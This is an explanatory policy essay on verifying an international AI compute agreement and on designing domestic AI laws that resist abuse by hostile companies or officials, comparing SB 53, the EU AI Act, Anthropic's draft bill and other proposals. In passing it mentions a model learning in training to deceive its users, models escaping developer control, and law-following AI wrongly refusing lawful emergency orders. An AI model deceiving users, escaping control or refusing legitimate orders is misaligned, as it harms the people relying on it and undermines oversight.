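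A country may also refuse inspections without having broken any rule. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. American intelligence agencies took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding it. If China kept inspectors out of a data centre, it might be hiding an illegal training run or protecting a lawful military project.

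The same problem arises even in a friendly inspection. In autumn 2026 METR, a research group that assesses risks from AI, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a lot of access but removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions because its staff had seen the evidence. The United States and China would have to find inspectors whom both governments trusted enough to give them similar access.

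### Three inspections or seven

Technical analysis alone cannot determine how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the Americans wanted seven. They never settled this or several other differences, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

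Each number reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert. For the Soviet Union, every extra visit also gave American spies an opportunity.

In an invented example, instruments record 20 suspicious events in a year, one of which is a secret test. Inspectors who choose events at random have a 15 per cent chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 35 per cent chance with seven. Scientists can calculate these percentages but not whether 35 per cent is enough, which depends on how much harm one secret test would do and how badly each government wants the treaty.

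Opponents of a test ban also drew on real technical doubts. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics argued that this alone made the ban unverifiable, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep it secret.

Later agreements suggest politics still matters a great deal. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, while START I, a nuclear treaty between the superpowers, scored 59. Wan and colleagues think negotiating conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Their scores depend on how they weighted each feature, so small differences mean little.

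The reference agreement would raise the same questions as the test ban. The two governments would have to decide how large a secret run the secretariat must be able to detect, how quickly, and how reliably. A politician who opposed the agreement could always describe some run that might escape detection.

### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement closer

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse:

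1. A state fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it limits access.
2. Limited access leaves its rival less sure that it is complying.
3. The agreement's opponents in the rival state use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the first state more afraid.

Better AI could speed this up. A program that detects secret training runs may also work out from harmless-looking reports how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Governments can also store the reports, so the inspected state has to worry about what future AI systems will find in them.

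Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means designing each monitoring channel to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected state should also be able to check what the channel collected, kept and passed on. In the reference agreement, the secretariat might receive only a signed weekly statement of whether any undeclared run had passed 10²⁶ operations. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, filterability would raise the level of monitoring that is safe without raising the level needed to deter cheating.

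Nobody has yet shown that filtering would work against a hostile government. Daley cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but none involved a whole monitoring system. Filtering also cannot stop a government from combining the weekly answers with what its spies and satellites find. Daley recommends that experts from both countries test possible methods together before their governments take fixed positions. The experts should also publish how much uncertainty remains.

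The history of nuclear inspections gives some reason for hope. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements, though undetected cheating would not appear in that record. Each of those systems followed a weaker one. For instance, the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. So fear of inspections doesn't have to keep growing, and a modest agreement may make a stronger one easier to reach.

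Some of the weaker verification systems failed badly. An early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it. Koopmanschap and Barten see a similar imbalance in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, which give more detail on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones.

### Detecting a run before it ends

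If monitoring has a chance q of detecting a secret training run in any one month, its chance of detecting a run that lasts m months is

1 − (1 − q)^m

This is because (1 − q)^m is the chance that the run escapes detection every month. If q is 20 per cent, a six-month run has a 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, chance of escaping detection and a 74 per cent chance of being detected.

Detection in the last week would be of little use, because the other country would need time to demand an explanation, visit the site and respond. If that takes two months, only detection at least two months before the end of the run counts:

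| Length of the run | Chance of detection before it ends | Chance of detection at least two months before it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 89% |
| 6 months | 74% | 59% |
| 3 months | 49% | 20% |
| 6 weeks | 28% | 0% |

A run that needs a fixed amount of computation is likely to take less time in future. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If a cheating state's largest site grew at that rate, a run that takes six months now would take three months after seven months of growth, and six weeks after 14. To keep a 74 per cent chance of detecting the six-week run, monitors would have to raise their monthly detection rate from 20 to 59 per cent. Larger sites are easier to spot, but that probably wouldn't help if the government ran the secret work inside a known data centre.

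The formula also assumes that the chance of detection each month is independent of what happened in earlier months, but a disguise that works one month will often keep working. Suppose inspectors can never see through the disguise at half of all secret sites, and have a 40 per cent chance of discovering each of the others every month. The average chance of detection in the first month is still 20 per cent, but the chance of detecting a site that runs for six months falls from 74 to 48 per cent. Adding a second, unrelated method of detection, such as a whistleblower programme, may therefore help more than further use of the first.

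Delay in detecting violations matters more for AI than for most weapons. If inspectors find an illegal missile, they can watch its owner destroy it. But the owner of a trained model can copy it to places inspectors do not know about, so even if they watch the owner delete one copy, they cannot be sure it was the last. The threat of punishment may still deter a country from cheating, even though punishment cannot undo the training.

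Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout each run, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity. The two countries would agree on the consequences in advance, from extra inspections to loss of access to each other's markets.

### What a compute threshold misses

The reference agreement measures compute because large training runs leave physical evidence before the model is finished. But the two governments would mainly worry about what the model can do, and compute is becoming a less reliable guide to that.

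On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that these included some that advanced the frontier (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Under the reference agreement, Anthropic could have trained most of that year's Claude models without declaring them.

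Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much recent progress had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for rules on large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Most developers keep their compute figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many other models a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss.

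Efficiency gains would soon make a lower threshold outdated as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

A developer can also make a model more capable after training, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a system which does this might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. It found that existing thresholds count only training compute. To cover the extra computing, the reference agreement would have to monitor how countries run their finished models, which would reveal far more about their companies and armed forces.

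The two governments could measure the models more directly. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that the figure does not reflect later training, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Inspectors would also need some access to a rival's model to check its figure, and the model is a much more valuable secret than the number of chips in a building. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported Pachocki's acknowledgment that even publishing OpenAI's own results helped competitors see where it stood.

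Daley still considers compute a reasonable thing to monitor for now, provided that both countries treat the threshold as temporary. But lowering it makes cheating easier to hide. With the same assumptions about the H100 as before, a secret site would need roughly this long to reach each threshold:

| Size of the secret site | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
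| 100,000 H100s | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 8 years | 10 months | 1 month |

A state that wants to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations within a month needs a site so large that it would be difficult to hide. For 10²⁵ operations, the site would be at the lower limit of what satellites reliably detect. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100 chips in an ordinary-looking building could reach that threshold in a month.

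## What AI rules should cover when no party is trusted

A treaty between rivals has to rely on things that inspectors can count, such as chips and operations. A government making law at home has more choice. It can regulate particular uses of AI, the models, the companies that build them, or its own agencies. A hostile company would avoid each kind of rule in a different way, and a hostile official would abuse each one differently:

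| What the rule covers | How a hostile company would avoid it | How a hostile official would abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific uses, such as screening job applicants | Sell a general-purpose model and leave the duty to its customers | Choose which of many ordinary users to prosecute |
| Models above a threshold | Train just below the threshold, or combine several smaller models | Move the threshold, or treat a critic's minor update as a new model |
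| Companies above a certain size | Split its spending among subsidiaries | Demand answers about any part of a critic's business |
| The government's own use of AI | Do the forbidden work as a contractor | Label the use as national security |

### Rules on uses and rules on models

A rule on how AI is used gives officials little discretion if the use is narrow and plainly harmful, such as making sexual deepfakes of real people. Broad rules are riskier because they leave officials more discretion. For example, HB 1709, a bill Texas lawmakers were considering until March 2025, would have made businesses write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, insurance or similar opportunities.

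*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that an algorithm decides who sees an employer's job advertisement on social media. The bill might have required an assessment for that too. Few businesses would fully comply with a law that broad, so a hostile official could nearly always find a violation by a business they disliked.

Rules on how models are used also don't cover dangers that arise before anyone uses them. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users may be the ones it deceives, and they will rarely be able to detect this.

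A rule on models applies to any model with a stated property, usually the amount of compute used to train it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons for using compute: it correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. But in September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The governor of California vetoed that bill the same month.

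Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count toward the threshold. If a developer uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.4 × 10²⁶ to generate its training data, the model exceeds the threshold only if the law counts both. A hostile company would argue for the lower figure, and a hostile official could apply the higher one to only some companies.

A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, when the public still relies on them to do so.

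### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the law on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, which US law regulates largely as institutions. A manufacturer's later actions rarely make a medicine more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight.

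A developer can also create risks that do not show up in any one model. It might let a spy steal a valuable training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or connect a capable model to a weaker one that knows about dangerous pathogens. A law that covers the whole company can address all of these risks. It can also require reports at fixed intervals on everything the company trains, stores or uses, so that the duty to report does not depend on whether a daily update counts as a new model. That would close one of the gaps that Kwon and Casper found in the rules on internal models.

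A company that planned to spend $1.8 billion might try to avoid regulation by splitting the money equally between two subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

The small number of firms also makes the law easier to misuse. An official who can ask about hiring, security and internal governance has the authority to burden a critic in many ways, at any time. Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what the law should require. They describe options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A hostile official could do far more damage with constant inspection than with disclosure.

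Supporters of use-based rules can rightly reply that a ban on a harmful act applies whichever model a criminal uses, including one from a small or foreign company. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 system. Total research spending is much higher than the cost of one run, but dangerous abilities could still spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient.

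The two approaches can apply to different groups. Large developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so a law can require them to disclose risks and protect the models' weights. Narrow bans on harmful acts can cover everyone else. This would give officials no general power over developers or users, but it would do little to stop a reckless developer from releasing a dangerous model.

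### Rules for the government's own AI

Rules on AI developers do not limit how governments use AI. The EU's AI Act limits some government uses. It restricts live facial recognition by police in public places and bans "social scoring", in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and then treats some of them unfairly. But the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even by private contractors.

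The EU AI Act's preamble gives two main reasons for exempting military and national security uses. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, and international law is a more suitable framework for military activities, including the use of lethal force. Another, practical reason is that ordinary disclosure duties could show an enemy how a weapon or a spy agency works.

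Civil liberties groups objected that the exclusion exempts the state, which has the most coercive power. Like a company, a state can mislead or exploit people, but it can also arrest them. If the worst outcome is a government using AI to find and silence its opponents, a law that regulates chatbots but exempts security services doesn't address it.

The exclusion has limits. The Act applies if police use a security service's system to investigate ordinary crime, and national constitutions and courts still bind the security service. However, somebody has to find out what the service is doing before a court can stop it, and the official who decides whether a system is "exclusively" for national security may want to hide the system.

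A government could keep technical details secret without exempting its agencies from all rules. For example, a law could forbid agencies to use AI to compile lists of lawful critics, and let judges or legislators with security clearance inspect records of how agencies use it. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Such a law would also have to cover purchased services, because US agencies have bought location data from brokers when they would have needed a warrant to demand the same data from a phone company.

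Winter and Bullock suggest that governments should be allowed to use only "law-following" AI, meaning systems that refuse illegal orders. Officials would test how reliably each system refuses, and the law would ban systems that did badly. This might restore some of the protection that Patel fears losing when obedient machines replace soldiers and clerks who can refuse. But a hostile government would write the tests, and its lawyers would tell the system that each order was lawful. Even under an honest government, a model might wrongly refuse a lawful order in an emergency.

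### Safeguards and what they cost

Published criteria make it harder for officials to invent reasons, but someone has to keep them up to date. The EU lets the European Commission change the thresholds in its AI Act, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency update definitions because legislatures are slow. The final version of SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and they argue that DeepSeek would have made that limit more or less obsolete within months. However, officials who can change a threshold could also use that power to favor a friend.

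Published deadlines prevent an official from stalling a release forever. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory federal testing that would let developers release a model if the testers don't finish in time. The plan would work only as well as the testers' capacity allowed. A hostile company could hand over its model late and in poor order, and a government friendly to that company could leave the testers short of staff.

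Court review makes officials justify their decisions to a judge they do not control. But it takes time, and judges may defer to the government on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. A judge who does not defer has to decide technical questions that experts dispute.

Dividing authority can protect developers or the public, depending on what happens when the authorities disagree. Suppose two agencies must both agree before the government blocks a model. If each has a 30 per cent chance of being hostile, independently of the other, there is a 9 per cent chance that both are. But if two honest agencies each recognise a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, also independently, they will both recognise it only 81 per cent of the time. If the law instead requires both to approve a release, a captured agency cannot approve a model alone, but a hostile one can block any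 model.

These figures assume independence, but two agencies whose heads serve the same president may turn hostile together. US states are more independent of Washington, so Winter and Bullock oppose blocking state AI laws before a federal standard replaces them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. If states keep regulating AI, developers may face inconsistent duties and a hostile official in any one state.

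Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power it has granted. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that a House draft from June 2026 would have blocked state laws on AI development for only three years. But expiry also removes good rules, and a hostile company can wait for the date and lobby against renewal. Legislators deciding on renewal also need to know how officials have used the power. Congress put an expiry date on the Patriot Act's power to collect records, but kept renewing that power while the phone-records programme was still secret.

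Independent auditors can check a company without giving officials access to all its secrets. Illinois has added compulsory outside audits to duties like those in SB 53, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The main weakness of audits is that companies may choose their own auditors, as they will under the White House Accord. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

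Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that AI developers choose some accredited auditors and that the government assign others. A hostile official could assign a hostile auditor, so random selection from an accredited list would be safer. Even then, officials could abuse their control over accreditation.

Whistleblower protection is less burdensome than most other safeguards and can check both companies and governments. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan bill that would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. That matters because releasing a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning would probably have been legal. Employers would face some frivolous lawsuits and might lose trade secrets. Workers also need more than one place to report, since an agency friendly with their employer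 may bury the complaint and a hostile one may exaggerate the danger. The same law could protect officials who report an order to punish a critic.

### When officials should have discretion

Even with these safeguards, lawmakers cannot write a rule for every danger in advance. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore recommends supervising developers as governments supervise banks. Supervisors read a company's internal documents, attend meetings and interview staff, and have wide discretion to act on what they learn. Under this proposal, developers would have to accept supervision to train models above a set amount of compute.

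Wills would let supervisors "prohibit, delay, order modifications to, or undo" a release, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. These are exactly the powers that a hostile official would want. Wills recognises that supervisors may act arbitrarily, become too friendly with the industry, or attract hackers who want the secrets they hold. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the article behind this proposal, argues that supervision is justified only if three conditions hold:

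- No other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.
- The goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve it.

The article concludes that frontier AI meets the conditions. The condition about risk is the hardest to satisfy if the government may be hostile, because whether it is met depends on who will hold power in ten years as well as who holds it now.

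Supervisors' access to information is easier to justify than their power to act on it. Only someone inside the company can find out what an unreleased model does, so fixed rules are a poor substitute for access. Fixed rules can do more to govern how supervisors act on what they find. A law might let supervisors look at almost anything but allow them to halt a model only on listed grounds. But *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* warns that supervisors without a credible threat become "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure". A hostile official could also still misuse access, for instance by demanding documents every week or leaking them to a competitor.

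### Building the capacity to regulate before using it

Winter and Bullock's strategy, which they call "radical optionality", also separates information from intervention. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and prepare to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
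2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
3. A dual-use technology that powerful will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for it.

Governments should therefore collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, set security standards and hire experts. The proposal is "radical" in its budget. Winter and Bullock would accept a 95 per cent chance that the money for a given measure is wasted, because a small improvement in such a large transition would be worth far more than the money spent. They are much more careful about measures that slow innovation.

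In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with all the recommendations. The measures would place little burden on developers, so his support is weak evidence that the industry would accept heavier rules later. A hostile company might even support preparation in the hope that it never ends. The strategy is weakest against a sudden disaster, since a government that waits for clear evidence may get it too late.

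Winter and Bullock take seriously the objection that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish enemies, so they leave out wider emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. They argue that much of the remaining capacity helps a government protect citizens without equally helping it threaten them. A government's skill at safety testing, for example, seems unlikely to cause harm.

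That is true of some kinds of testing, such as checking whether a model refuses to help make a biological weapon, but less true of testing how well a model can hack. Officials who can measure which models are best at breaking into computers also know which ones to use against journalists or opposition parties. The June 2026 order gave this testing to the National Security Agency, a spy agency. Putting the testers in a separate civilian body, with limits on what they may share, would reduce the risk but slow the government's response to real attacks.

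A new government can also turn other kinds of capacity to new purposes. It could tell experts hired to find dangerous models to look for politically awkward answers instead. An agency with the power to update the definition of "frontier model" could stretch it to cover a small developer that annoys the president. Security standards would be voluntary under the plan, but it suggests making them a condition of federal contracts. Officials could then fail a company they disliked.

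But a government that knows little about AI can still do harm. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, before any federal testing process existed. Better testers might have shown officials that a narrower restriction would be enough, and the testers' records might have helped a court expose any official who acted dishonestly. Government testing is therefore safest when people outside the executive branch can also see the evidence it produces.

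### Four designs compared

The table compares four real designs. SB 53 and the EU's rules are law, and the other two are proposals in the US Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Anthropic's leaked draft | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties, though the Commission can add other models | 10²⁵ operations and a $500 million revenue test | Superintelligence, or listed "precursor" traits |
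| Who can stop a model | Nobody under this law | The Commission, subject to later court review | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Congress, through the ban itself |
| Main check on the company | Published promises, incident reports and some whistleblower protection | Reports to the Commission, which can also test models | Outside evaluations every 180 days | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
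| Easiest way for a hostile company to avoid it | Promise very little | Dispute whether a modified model is a new one | Hire a lenient evaluator | Deny that its system has the traits, or move abroad |
| Easiest way for a hostile official to abuse it | Sue a critic over a vague promise | Order a critic's model off the market while the case continues | Avoid the court by using other powers | Find a precursor trait in a critic's system |

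SB 53 is hard for officials to abuse because it gives them little power, but that and its small penalties make it less useful against a hostile company. The EU's rules are much stronger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. A court challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision. This lets the Commission act quickly against a hostile company, but it also means the Commission could do harm before a judge intervenes if it were hostile itself.

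Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16 after the company had circulated it in Congress, takes the opposite approach. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*).

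Safety advocates were angry about several parts of Anthropic's draft AI bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm its developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also override many state safety laws without letting the Commerce Department set stronger standards later. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape.

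Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and "should be guarded against abuse". The company promised to rewrite the part about state laws and said it was open to changing the thresholds. Anthropic has good reason to fear a hostile government after what happened to it in 2026. It also has a commercial reason to want its models to be hard to block, and the draft would serve both interests.

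The draft might not protect Anthropic from another letter like the one it received in June. The draft bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model, but Cimino said the new procedure would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If so, a hostile official could use those powers to avoid seeking a judge's permission, which an honest official following the new procedure would need.

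The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would leave officials less room to judge risk case by case. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with the listed precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. The magazine Reason has argued that this would criminalise AI that people already use. If the traits are that broad, officials would have to choose which systems to pursue, and so would regain much of their discretion. A developer that secretly ignored the ban would gain a large lead over those that obeyed, so the ban needs inspectors with wide access to companies.

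### Block first or go to court first

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that officials might abuse a power to block models, especially by threatening to use it. He still wants the government to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. He adds that the government can already do this in practice, as it did with Fable 5, and that a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be better.

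Blocking a model before a court rules can do more or less harm than waiting for the ruling, depending on how often the government's requests are justified. Suppose a court takes 20 days to rule, a dangerous model does 10 units of harm each day it stays in use, and wrongly blocking a safe model does 2 units a day. If 70 per cent of requests are justified, waiting does an average of 140 units of harm per request, and blocking first does 12. If only 10 per cent are justified, waiting does 20 units and blocking first does 36. With these invented figures, blocking first does less harm whenever more than about 17 per cent of requests are justified, however long the court takes.

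This appears to favour blocking first, since even a fairly bad government may be right one time in six. But the share of justified requests would probably fall once officials could block a model without a judge's approval, because blocking would become an easy way to hurt a critic. A wrongful block could also do much more harm than 2 units a day if the model helped people organise against the government before an election.

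Under US workplace safety law, a judge can order an employer to remove an imminent danger without first hearing from the employer, but the order lasts no more than five days. A similar rule for AI would limit how long an official could mislead a judge who had heard only one side. But five days might be too little time for the government to test a complicated model before a developer with something to hide could argue its case.

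Such an order would not help once a developer had published a dangerous model's weights. To prevent publication, the government would have to examine the model before release and be able to refuse permission. A hostile official could use the same power to block the release of a critic's model. Requiring more hearings or approvals would make such a refusal harder, but it would also give a hostile developer more time to release the model.
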